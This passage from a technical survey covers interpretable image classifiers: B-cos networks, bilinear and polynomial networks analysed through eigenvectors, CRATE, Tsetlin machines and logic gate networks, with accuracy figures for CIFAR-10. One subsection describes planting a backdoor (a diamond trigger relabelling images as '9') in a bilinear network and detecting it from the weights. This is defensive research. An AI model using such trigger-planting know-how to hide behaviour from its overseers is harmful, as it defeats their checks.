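The original B-cos networks were convolutional and had to be trained from scratch. The 2023 paper extended the design to vision transformers, whose attention layers already compute a weighted sum with weights that depend on the image. The largest versions came within a point of standard transformers on ImageNet, but the smallest scored 10.3 points lower. The pixel map is also slightly incomplete for transformers, because it leaves out the learned numbers they add to encode each patch's position.

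In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted trained standard networks into B-cos networks instead of training new ones from scratch. They observed that a standard ReLU network is already a B-cos network with $B=1$ and biases, so they removed the biases, raised $B$ to 2 and continued training. Compared with training a B-cos network from scratch, this reached the same accuracy 4.7 times faster for a DenseNet-121 and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. After one pass through the training data, the maps already looked similar to those of ordinary B-cos networks. For CIFAR-10, this suggests a way to give an accurate pretrained network exact maps, though the published tests concern ImageNet and CLIP, a large model that matches images with text.

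The same paper weakens part of the original explanation for why B-cos maps are readable, which was that scaling the weights to length 1 forces alignment. A normalisation layer directly after the unit cancels any effect of the weights' length, so Arya and colleagues left the weights unscaled and got equally good maps. The cosine factor seems to be the main reason the maps are readable.

Raising $B$ further doesn't always help. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the design to language models, reports that at $B=2.5$ the best-aligned units aligned even better, but some others aligned very poorly and the explanations became sparser. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the design to models that generate images.

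A contribution map shows where the evidence is, but not whether a highlighted ear counted because of its shape or its colour. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inserting a sparse autoencoder, a layer that rewrites the network's internal responses as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. The later layers receive only this rewritten version. Each logit is then an exact sum of contributions from patterns, and each pattern has an exact map back to the pixels. In one example, a pattern that responds to yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The classes share these patterns, so the same wheel pattern can contribute to the logits of several vehicle classes.

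In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that assigns each of its last feature maps to one class and averages them to get the class score. These maps are identical to Grad-CAM's but, unlike a B-cos map, they don't trace the score back to the pixels.

Groß and colleagues extended B-cos units to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. One of their tests turns handwritten digits into graphs of small image regions, each described by its brightness and position. Some of the maps give credit to corners that look empty, because a region's position is also an input and can contribute to the score. This credit is still an exact measure of what those regions contributed.

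## Models that can be analysed from their weights and equations

A B-cos network produces an exact map for each photograph, but that map applies only to that photograph. Other designs keep the model's formula simple enough to analyse once for all images. The most developed design replaces ReLU with multiplication, so each class score becomes a polynomial in the pixel values, and its coefficients can be computed from the weights. This approach works well on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, such networks are as accurate as standard ones, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of their weights.

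### Why ReLU gets in the way

Suppose a ReLU unit computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how clearly an ear and whiskers show. If $x_2=0.2$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.8 leaves the output at 0. If $x_2=0.9$, the same change raises the output from 0 to 0.7. The weight on $x_1$ is 1 in both cases, so the ear's contribution can't be read from the weight alone. It also depends on the other inputs, which help determine whether the sum is positive. A layer of 20 such units has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) on-off patterns, each with its own linear formula.

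A unit that computes $x_1x_2$ has no such switch. The ear's effect still depends on the whiskers, but it does so in the same way for every image, so one coefficient describes their interaction.

A bilinear layer consists entirely of units like this. Each unit $a$ has two weight vectors, $w_a$ and $v_a$, and multiplies the two weighted sums:

$$h_a(x)=(w_a^{\top}x)\,(v_a^{\top}x)$$

If the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of these units with weights $p_{ca}$, the weights can be collected into a single matrix:

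$$s_c(x)=\sum_a p_{ca}\,(w_a^{\top}x)(v_a^{\top}x)=x^{\top}\Big(\sum_a p_{ca}\,w_av_a^{\top}\Big)x=x^{\top}Q_c\,x$$

The entry of $Q_c$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight on $x_ix_j$ in the score for class $c$. Since $x_ix_j$ equals $x_jx_i$, only the sum of entries $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ affects the score, so replacing both with their average makes the matrix symmetric without changing any score. The row of weights $x^{\top}Q_c$ is also an exact linear map for the image $x$, and the fixed matrix $Q_c$ determines how that map changes from one image to the next.

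For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values, a symmetric $Q_c$ has about 4.7 million different entries, far too many to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore split it into eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors $q_i$ at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the score becomes

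$$s_c(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i^{\top}x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern with the same shape as the input. The model measures how well the image matches the pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. No term mixes two patterns, so their contributions add up.

### Two pixels, worked through

Take a single unit that multiplies two pixels, with $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$. The product $wv^{\top}$ has one nonzero entry, a 1 in the top right corner. Averaging it with its mirror image gives

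$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue ½, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −½. The score is therefore

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The first pattern responds to the total brightness of the two pixels, and the second subtracts for any difference between them. For pixel values of 0.8 and 0.6, the terms are 0.49 and −0.01, which add up to 0.48, the product. For 0.8 and 0, they are 0.16 and −0.16, which cancel. The unit is a soft version of "both pixels are bright", and a reader can see this from the two eigenvectors without running the model on an image.

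Squaring removes the sign of the match, so an eigenvector responds equally to its pattern and to the pattern's negative. If an eigenvector is drawn with positive regions in blue and negative regions in red, an image that covers only one colour produces a strong response, and an image that covers both produces a weak one.

### What the eigenvectors show on digits

Pearce and colleagues' MNIST network compresses the image linearly to a few hundred values, applies one bilinear layer, and then computes ten scores. Because the first step is linear, its weights can turn any eigenvector back into an image.

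For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The patterns with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two detect the bottom part. The patterns with negative eigenvalues are harder to interpret, but they mostly match strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the main patterns detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

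*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, measured how much of the model these pictures capture. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. A hundred pictures therefore account for nearly all of the model's accuracy across the ten digits, which is about as close as any image classifier in this field has come to a short global explanation. The patterns are also stable, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 for the top eigenvectors of separately trained networks.

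The patterns can also explain individual decisions. For one badly drawn 5, the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 responded about equally. The network still classified it correctly, because the negative patterns reduced the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5.

But looking at one eigenvector at a time can be misleading. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines across the middle, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so it probably cancels the mistake. Another eigenvector for 1 combines strokes of two different slants, one in its positive part and one in its negative part. Although the formula is exact, the mathematics doesn't guarantee that each eigenvector represents a single feature.

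### Overfitting found without any images

Some networks trained without added noise had eigenvectors with strong values at scattered pixels near the border, where digits almost never have ink. These networks had apparently learned quirks of a few unusual training images. Adding random noise during training removed the border values and gave cleaner strokes.

A test set would hardly have revealed this dependence, because the border pixels are nearly always dark in test images too. In the earlier paper, noise raised validation accuracy only from 98.05% to 98.34%. The dependence can be seen directly in the weights, because they determine how the model responds even to inputs that nobody has collected.

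Pearce and colleagues then tested whether the border patterns affect decisions. They used the eigenvectors to build a faint mask by hand, restricted it to border pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of images, and added it to ordinary digits. Accuracy fell more than with a random version of the mask, and the network often gave the digit the mask was designed to produce, which is much stronger evidence than the pictures alone.

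They also returned to Casper's hidden rule, which was based on an image's similarity to one picture of a 1 or its negative. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had needed several methods, the dataset and a hint to find it. In a bilinear network trained on the same rule, one eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the hidden picture. The other eigenvalues were close to zero and seemed partly to reflect overfitting.

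This comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The method cannot analyse Casper's original convolutional network, so Pearce and colleagues solved the puzzle for a new model of their own. The rule also suits the new model unusually well, because a single squared match with a threshold gives the same result for a picture and its negative.

### Stacking the layers

A single bilinear layer scores an image using products of two values. If a second layer multiplies the first layer's outputs together, the score depends on products of four values, and with three layers it depends on products of eight. A matrix has one weight for each pair of values, so it can't represent these longer products, and eigenvectors can't be used to analyse them.

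Pearce and colleagues analysed a two-layer MNIST network by finding the second layer's eigenvectors for each digit, then treating each eigenvector as an output of the first layer and finding its eigenvectors in turn. The resulting patterns made sense. Sharp lines specific to a 6 counted in favour of "6", while vague 6-like shapes counted against it, presumably to reject other digits that resemble a 6. But with 300 values per layer, each digit has 300 second-layer patterns and 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer ones, and a third layer would multiply that by 300 again.

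In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth with χ-nets, which stack bilinear layers between a linear input step and a linear output step. Each layer also receives a constant input of 1. Multiplying a value by 1 leaves it unchanged, so the layers can pass on simple terms as well as products.

A three-layer χ-net is a polynomial of degree up to eight. With 256 values per layer plus the constant, a full table of its coefficients would have 257⁸ entries for each class, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. A table with more than two directions is called a tensor. Nobody has to write this one out, because the network's weights store it in compressed form as a tree of small tables containing one copy of the third layer, two of the second, four of the first and eight of the image. This arrangement is called a tensor network, and mathematicians have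 methods for simplifying it.

Such a method is necessary even for a linear network. Suppose the first layer computes $h_1=100x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$, and the second computes $y=0.01h_1+5h_2$. The whole network computes $y=x_1+5x_2$, so $x_2$ has five times the weight of $x_1$, even though the first layer alone makes $h_1$ seem a hundred times as important as $h_2$.

The algorithm that Dooms and colleagues propose has three steps:

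1. **Orthogonalise.** Start at the input and split each layer's table into a part that preserves lengths and angles and a remainder that holds all the stretching. Keep the first part and multiply the remainder into the next layer. The network's output doesn't change, but all differences in scale end up at the output. In the toy network, the first layer now passes on $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged, and the second has weights (1, 5).
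2. **Diagonalise.** Start at the output and work back. At each connection between layers, compute a matrix $G$ that measures how strongly every direction affects the final result, taking all later layers into account. Its eigenvectors, sorted by eigenvalue, rank the directions. In the toy network, $G$ is the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (5, 25). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 26, in the direction (1, 5).
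3. **Truncate.** Drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. The toy network needs only one hidden value, $(x_1+5x_2)/\sqrt{26}$, in place of two.

The eigenvalues also give an upper bound on the error. If the part discarded at every connection is small enough, the shortened network's coefficients differ from the original's by no more than a chosen fraction. Dooms and colleagues have not yet derived a bound on the loss of accuracy from this.

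### Street numbers instead of handwriting

Dooms and colleagues tested the method on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but the researchers converted them to greyscale. A linear model gets only 23% right.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

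The χ-net design lowers accuracy here by 1.5 to 2.2 points at every depth, though Dooms and colleagues describe the accuracy as equal or nearly equal.

The three-layer network was far simpler than its size suggests. Removing about 70% of its hidden dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. Analysing each layer separately would not have shown this. One measure of how many dimensions matter gave 83, 166, 101 and 229 for the four connections when each was analysed alone, and 2, 3, 13 and 6 with the new algorithm.

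In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight (measured by the sum of squares) was on products with the constant 1, so these layers mostly add patterns and do little multiplication. Dooms and colleagues could therefore take the eigenvectors of the last layer and trace them back to the image as if the earlier layers were linear. The results look like typical digits. Treating the earlier layers as linear is an approximation, but the decomposition itself is exact.

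This simplicity makes the network easier to interpret, but it also makes the experiment a weak test of deep networks. Most of the multiplication happens in a single layer, and going from one layer to four gains only 2.7 points. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small models, and that deeper ones may involve interactions across many layers, which are harder to interpret. The computation also grows with the fourth power of a layer's width, so doubling the width takes 16 times as much computation, although they found memory to be the tighter limit.

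Ranking directions by weight alone also ignores that photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A direction with a large coefficient may therefore matter less often than one with a small coefficient. Dooms and colleagues plan to include image statistics, which would make the analysis less independent of data.

### Comparing two networks without running them

The same algebra can measure whether two networks compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define the similarity of networks $A$ and $B$ as

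$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\mathbb E[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\|A(x)\|^2\;\mathbb E\|B(x)\|^2}}$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs made of random bell-curve noise. For polynomials this average has an exact formula in the weights, so no sampling is necessary. It is the kind of deduction that ARC can only approximate for ReLU networks. The similarity is 1 only when one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's. For example, a network that multiplies two pixels and one that computes $\frac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\frac14(x_1-x_2)^2$ have different weights and a similarity of 1.

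One of their tests concerns a backdoor, a hidden response planted during training. They trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN, then continued training it after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and relabelling those images "9". When the diamond was present, the network then answered "9" 96% of the time, while its test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the network saved before the attack from those saved after it.

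| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Similarity formula | 0.24 |
| Similarity formula, class "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last method works best, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. The formula detects a change and locates it in the right class without any images, but it needs a clean version of the network for comparison and doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

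### Where the CIFAR-10 evidence stops

Polynomial networks are accurate enough on CIFAR-10 to make this kind of analysis worth trying there. *Π-nets* (2020) removed the ReLUs from a ResNet-18, which turned it into a polynomial, and came close to the original's accuracy. *Multilinear Operator Networks* (Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024) introduced MONet, which forms all its products by multiplying pairs of weighted sums. It reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.4% for a ResNet-18 and 90.7% for a Π-net without activation functions. On ImageNet, the polynomial networks in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) match or exceed the accuracy of comparable networks with activation functions.

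Cheng and colleagues also give a best-case example of reading an equation from a model. They trained a polynomial model on the numbers of predators and prey in a simulated population. The true equation for the prey was $1.56x-1.12xy$, and the trained model gave $1.56x-1.12001xy$. But that problem has two variables, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Each of the smaller MONet's 32 blocks can multiply the polynomial's degree by four, so the degree could reach 4³², or about 2 × 10¹⁹, compared with eight for the χ-net on SVHN.

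MONet also contains normalisation layers that divide by a quantity computed from the image, so it is not strictly a polynomial. Wang and colleagues replaced such layers with ones that use only addition and multiplication, which reduced their small convolutional model's ImageNet accuracy from 83.9% to 82.7%. A fully polynomial classifier for photographs is therefore possible with a modest loss of accuracy.

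*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extended the eigenvector method to convolutions in networks trained by reinforcement learning. A 3-by-3 bilinear filter on a colour image has a 27-by-27 matrix for each output, whose 27 eigenvectors can be displayed as small coloured tiles.

Even so, nobody seems to have published an analysis of a CIFAR-10 classifier's weights using these methods. The field is small, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) covers only three substantive works on interpretability, nearly all of them recent. CIFAR-10 is also likely to be harder than digits. A 5 has roughly the same strokes in the same place every time, while a cat may face either way and fill any part of the frame, so a few fixed patterns are unlikely to be enough. Dooms and colleagues note that when data are scarce and training makes many passes over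 them, ReLU networks keep improving while χ-nets sometimes don't. This could be a problem on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images.

Tensor structure doesn't by itself make features meaningful. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) examined networks that store ordinary layers as chains of smaller tensors. On MNIST, their internal features were no more class-specific than a normal layer's. The paper still recommends the approach because the chains provide more places to inspect within a layer.

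### Scoring an explanation by its length

A polynomial can be rewritten in many equivalent ways, as the two-pixel example shows, so we need a way to choose the version that explains the model best. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the explanation that takes the fewest bits to describe while keeping the error within a limit set by the user. Of the four requirements for full understanding, their proposal treats exactness as a condition and shortness as the goal.

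They split the length into two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the model's components and the connections between them. Interpretation complexity is the additional effort of relating each component to something a person understands.

The worked example is a linear model that takes 64 input values and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each component or wire counts as 16 bits.

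| Version of the model | Weights | Components and wires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table | 256 | 3 | 2,096 bits |
| Shared first step, then separate animal and colour parts | 208 | 10 | 1,824 bits |
| Same, but colour no longer uses the shared step | 200 | 9 | 1,744 bits |

The last version is the shortest, and a person would also prefer it because animal and colour no longer share any computation. It passes the faithfulness test only if the model computes the two separately, since otherwise it would give different answers from the model.

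Like ARC's surprise accounting, this method works in bits, but it counts the bits needed to write down the model itself in its simplest form. A computer can minimise that number automatically.

Nobody can yet measure the second part of the length. A rewrite can save bits and leave components that are harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shortening a model always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of component people find easier to understand. This is true almost by construction, and the hard part is finding such a code. They conjecture that whatever lets a model do well usually corresponds to human concepts, but the CIFAR-10 networks that relied on a few scattered pixels are a reason to doubt this. The paper contains no experiments on images.

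### Forcing most weights to zero

Another way to simplify a model is to force nearly all its weights to zero during training, so that each unit has only a few connections to follow. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced language models trained this way, called weight-sparse transformers, in the 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Gauderis and colleagues list them as an example of a design that is simple from the start.

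Gao and colleagues compared circuit sizes at equal performance, a method that is also useful outside language models. Otherwise, a circuit might be small only because it does the task badly, or because the model is weak and does less. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right quotation mark, they removed units from each model by fixing them at their average values. They then counted the connections in the smallest circuit they could find that still reached a set loss. At this loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability. However, sparse models take far more computation to train to the same ability.

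Those experiments cover only text and code, and there seems to be no image version. Researchers have long removed most of the weights from CIFAR-10 networks, but usually to save memory or to study training, without checking whether the remaining circuits are easier to understand. The comparison would be easy to adapt to images. One could train a dense and a sparse classifier to the same accuracy, set a target loss for telling cats from dogs, and count the connections each needs to reach it. Hadad and colleagues proved 19-filter circuits for a small ResNet, but there are no circuits from a comparable sparse network, so it is hard to say whether 19 filters is a lot.

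### CRATE, a network derived from an objective

Some researchers use "white-box" for a network whose layers have a mathematical justification. The best-known example is CRATE, a vision transformer that Yaodong Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. Its designers first state what a good set of patch vectors $Z$ should look like, then derive layers that move the vectors in that direction. The objective to maximise is

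$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\|Z\|_0$$

$R(Z)$ estimates how many bits it takes to describe all the vectors to a given precision, and $R^c(Z;U)$ does the same after projecting them onto a few learned low-dimensional subspaces $U$. $\|Z\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries, and $\lambda$ weights this count. A high value means that the vectors are spread out overall but compact within each subspace, with few active entries.

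Each layer takes two steps. The first reduces $R^c$ by moving the vectors towards the subspaces, and after some approximations its formula becomes a simplified form of a transformer's attention. The second makes the vectors sparser by subtracting a small constant and applying a ReLU. This gives a stated purpose to two parts that engineers found by trial and error.

After pretraining on ImageNet and further training on CIFAR-10, the larger CRATE models reached about 97% accuracy, roughly the same as ordinary small vision transformers but below the 99.6% of the best pretrained systems.

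CRATE makes the role of each layer understandable. A researcher can measure the terms of the objective after each layer to check whether it works as intended, and Yu and colleagues found that the compression and sparsity terms mostly improved with depth. But the objective has no terms for classes such as cats. Training on class labels determines the subspaces, and the derivation doesn't show what each one represents. The layers also contain ReLUs and attention, so the eigenvector analysis doesn't apply. To find out why the model classified the tabby as a cat, a researcher has to study the trained weights or attention maps afterwards, as with a standard network.

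### Networks built from named functions

The nodes of a Compositional Function Network are elementary functions with known formulas. The designer combines them in sequence, in parallel or with conditions that choose between them, and the whole network can still learn by ordinary training. The 2025 paper of the same name reports 85.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with convolutional nodes and 96.24% with a hybrid version whose individual nodes are less readable.

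The first figure is close to that of the large patch dictionaries and well below a ResNet-20. The second is above the 92% to 94% of small standard networks, but it comes from the less readable version, so it doesn't show that a model can be fully readable without losing accuracy. The 11-point gap roughly indicates how much the less readable parts contribute, though other differences between the two models may account for some of it.

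Knowing each node's formula can help when the data is a table. If a node computes $e^{-(z-40)^2/50}$ and $z$ is a patient's age, the model gives most weight to patients around 40, and a doctor can object if that seems wrong. For a photograph, $z$ is a weighted sum of pixels or of earlier responses. A convolution also has a known formula, but beyond the first layer its inputs are not named quantities like age. A bilinear layer avoids this problem on digits because its algebra combines all the steps into one pattern that can be drawn on the image. A chain of different functions generally can't be combined this way, so a reader still has to work out what each number inside it means.

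## Decisions as logical rules and programs

Some designers avoid numbers as far as they can by building a classifier from yes/no conditions, such as "this pixel is bright and the one beside it is dark", or from ordinary program code. Anyone can understand a single part of these models, but the versions that do well on CIFAR-10 have thousands or millions of parts, and it is less clear that anyone can understand them together.

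### Turning a photograph into yes/no facts

Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced the Tsetlin machine in 2018. It classifies with clauses. Each clause is a logical AND of simple conditions and counts as a vote for or against a class. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) adapted the machine to images by sliding each clause over the picture like a convolutional filter.

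The clauses need yes/no inputs, so the first step is to turn colours into bits. Thermometer encoding compares each colour value with several thresholds and writes a 1 for each threshold the value exceeds and a 0 for each of the others. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, red values of 0.6 and 0.7 both become 1, 1, 0, so the two values are indistinguishable to the model. With eight thresholds per colour, a CIFAR-10 photograph becomes 24,576 bits.

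Other encodings preserve different information. Adaptive Gaussian thresholding compares each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which keeps shapes visible in shadow but discards overall brightness. Canny edge detection marks each detected edge pixel with a 1. A histogram of oriented gradients records which edge directions are common in each part of the image.

### One clause on a tiny patch

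Take a patch of two by two pixels with one bit each, 1 for bright and 0 for dark. Call the top row $a, b$ and the bottom row $c, d$. The clause

$$C=a\wedge\lnot b\wedge d$$

is true if $a$ and $d$ are bright and $b$ is dark. It ignores $c$. Now slide it over this three-by-three image:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The window fits in four places. In the top right corner, $a=1$, $b=0$ and $d=1$, so the clause is true there. In the other three places, the top left pixel of the window is dark, so the clause is false. The clause counts as true for the whole image if it is true in at least one place. It then adds one vote no matter how many places match, whereas a sum of patch scores would count each match.

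A clause can also include conditions on the window's row and column, so that it can match only in part of the picture. The score for a class is the weighted number of true clauses in its favour minus the weighted number against it:

$$v(x)=\sum_j w_j^+C_j^+(x)-\sum_j w_j^-C_j^-(x)$$

The weights $w$ are whole numbers, and the class with the highest score wins.

### How training builds the clauses

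Each clause has a counter for every possible condition and includes the condition while the counter is in the upper half of its range. These counters are Tsetlin automata, simple learning devices that M. L. Tsetlin described in 1961, and training uses no gradients.

For a clause that votes for "cat", a training image can change the counters in two ways:

- **The image shows a cat.** If the clause matches a patch, the counter of every condition that holds in that patch goes up by one, which makes the clause more specific. The counters of the other conditions go down, but only with a small probability that the designer sets. If the clause matches nowhere, all its counters go down with that probability, so it gradually sheds conditions and becomes easier to satisfy.
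- **The image shows something else.** If the clause matches anyway, the counters of the conditions that don't hold in the patch go up. Eventually one of them enters the clause and blocks the match.

If several patches match, the program picks one at random. For clauses that vote against "cat", it swaps the two procedures.

Suppose the clause above votes for "cat" but matches a patch from a photograph of a dog, with $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$ and $d=1$. The condition "$c$ is dark" is false for this patch, so the condition's counter rises. After enough such false matches, the clause may become $a\wedge\lnot b\wedge\lnot c\wedge d$, which no longer matches this patch.

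The designer also sets a target $T$ for the vote total $v$. On a cat image, the program limits $v$ to the range from $-T$ to $T$, then updates each clause for "cat" with probability $(T-v)/2T$. If the target is 4 and the total is 2, the probability is one in four. At 4 the updates stop, so the program doesn't train more clauses to recognise a common pattern once enough already do.

### The record on CIFAR-10

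On handwritten digits the convolutional version averaged 99.33%, and on Fashion-MNIST 91.18%. Colour photographs have been much harder.

| Year | Model | Clauses in each machine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | One convolutional machine, on a modified CIFAR-10 | – | 60.7% |
| 2023 | One machine with Drop Clause | 60,000 | 75.1% |
| 2023 | Four combined | 2,000 | 75.1% |
| 2024 | Best single machine | 64,000 | 75.4% |
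| 2024 | 22 combined | 64,000 | 82.8% |
| 2025 | One machine | 2,000 per class | 65% |

Drop Clause leaves out random clauses during training to reduce overfitting. The combined models come from *TMComposites* (Granmo, 2023), which trains separate machines on different encodings of the same photographs. It divides each machine's scores by the difference between that machine's highest and lowest scores, so that no machine dominates just because its totals are larger, and then adds the results.

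The four machines reached only 57.0% to 63.5% on their own, so combining them added at least 11.6 points. Granmo attributes the gain to specialisation. The machine with adaptive thresholds was most confident on images with large structures, and one with thermometer encoding was most confident on images with distinctive colour textures. The evidence is a handful of pictures from each end of the confidence ranking, but the jump in accuracy suggests that the machines make different mistakes.

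*An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* (Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo, 2024) extended the idea to 22 machines with seven encodings. With 2,000 clauses each, the machines together reached 79.5% accuracy. Using 32 times as many clauses, at least 1.4 million in total, raised this only to 82.8%. That is about nine points below a ResNet-20 and almost the same as the smallest linear patch dictionary.

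*Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (Helin, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) still listed 82.8% as the best Tsetlin result. Work on the method continues, with new software such as *torchtsetlin* (2026), a PyTorch library.

### What a reader sees

Helin and colleagues also show how their 65% model voted on one photograph of a ship. Clauses voting for "ship" matched most often, followed by those for "automobile" and "frog". Every class, including "ship", also had matching clauses against it, and the animal classes had the most. The votes therefore gave strong evidence that the picture did not show an animal, but distinguished less clearly between a ship and a car.

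The vote totals can also help find the model's weaknesses. On the 1,231 test images where the model was most confident, it was right 93.2% of the time. Images that matched few clauses tended to be blurry or low in contrast. Helin and colleagues suspect the thermometer encoding is the cause, because when most pixels have similar values, most of the bits are the same and carry little information. They suggest adjusting the contrast before encoding the images.

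Vote counts don't show which patterns the clauses match, though. Granmo and colleagues print some digit clauses as ten-by-ten grids of 1s, 0s and asterisks, where an asterisk means either value, along with the positions where each clause may match. The clauses they selected for the digit 0 trace parts of its outline and together form the whole shape. But that model has 8,000 clauses per class, more than anyone would read.

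Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) combine clauses into pictures in *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*. To explain how one image was classified, their program takes every clause that matches the image and votes for the class. It draws each clause's conditions at the position where the clause matches, multiplies each drawing by the clause's weight and adds the drawings together. In the pictures for digits, red marks pixels that should be bright and blue marks pixels that should be dark.

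A global picture of a class is harder to make, because a clause can match in many places. Shende and colleagues count how often each clause matches at each position during training, then draw it at those positions, more strongly where it matched more often. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation. The pictures are recognisable for digits and for a set of celebrity portraits, where "smiling" and "high cheekbones" share most of their patterns.

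Both kinds of picture omit the clauses that vote against a class, although these made up much of the evidence in the ship example. Adding up the drawings also hides which conditions each AND required to hold together. The portraits are aligned so that a mouth is always in about the same place, but CIFAR-10 photographs are not, so a global picture of a cat would probably be a blur.

The exact global explanation is the list of clauses, which for the 65% model means 20,000 clauses with up to 64 conditions each, or up to 1.28 million conditions in total. But unlike a filter deep inside a ResNet, each clause refers directly to pixels, so a reader can understand it without first understanding any other clause.

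### Networks made of logic gates

Logic gate networks lose that advantage because they stack simple operations in layers. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) built classifiers from units that each take two bits and output one. Each unit is one of the 16 possible gates of this kind, which include AND, OR and XOR. The wiring is random and stays fixed, and training only chooses the gate at each unit.

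Ordinary training cannot make such a choice directly, because it works through small adjustments and there is nothing halfway between AND and OR. Petersen and colleagues therefore use soft versions during training. Each input $a$ or $b$ becomes a probability of being 1, so AND becomes $ab$, OR becomes $a+b-ab$, and XOR becomes $a+b-2ab$. Each unit outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates:

$$\text{output}=\sum_{i=0}^{15}p_i\,f_i(a,b)$$

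For $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, AND gives 0.18, OR gives 0.92 and XOR gives 0.74. If the unit puts a weight of 0.7 on AND, 0.2 on OR and 0.1 on XOR, it outputs about 0.38. Training adjusts the weights, and most units settle on one gate. Afterwards the program keeps only the gate with the largest weight, so this unit becomes an AND gate.

The last layer has a large group of units for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s. The accuracies below are for the final networks, made of hard gates.

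| Design | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random wiring, 2022 | 48,000 | 51.27% |
| Random wiring, 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| Convolutional, 2024 | 0.40 million | 60.38% |
| Convolutional, 2024 | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| Convolutional, 2024 | 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| Convolutional, 2024 | 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| Convolutional, 2024 | 61.0 million | 86.29% |

In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) gained most of the improvement from three changes. They replaced single gates with small trees of gates that slide over the image, pooled neighbouring results with OR, and started training with most gates passing on one of their inputs. Without the last change, the accuracy of the 28.9-million-gate network fell from 84.99% to 76.18%. The three largest networks also start from hand-specified edge and curvature detectors.

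These networks are designed for speed. The 80.17% version classifies a photograph in 24 nanoseconds on a programmable chip. They are also a good test of whether a network built from simple parts is understandable as a whole, because their parts are about as simple as useful parts can be.

### Why simple gates are not enough

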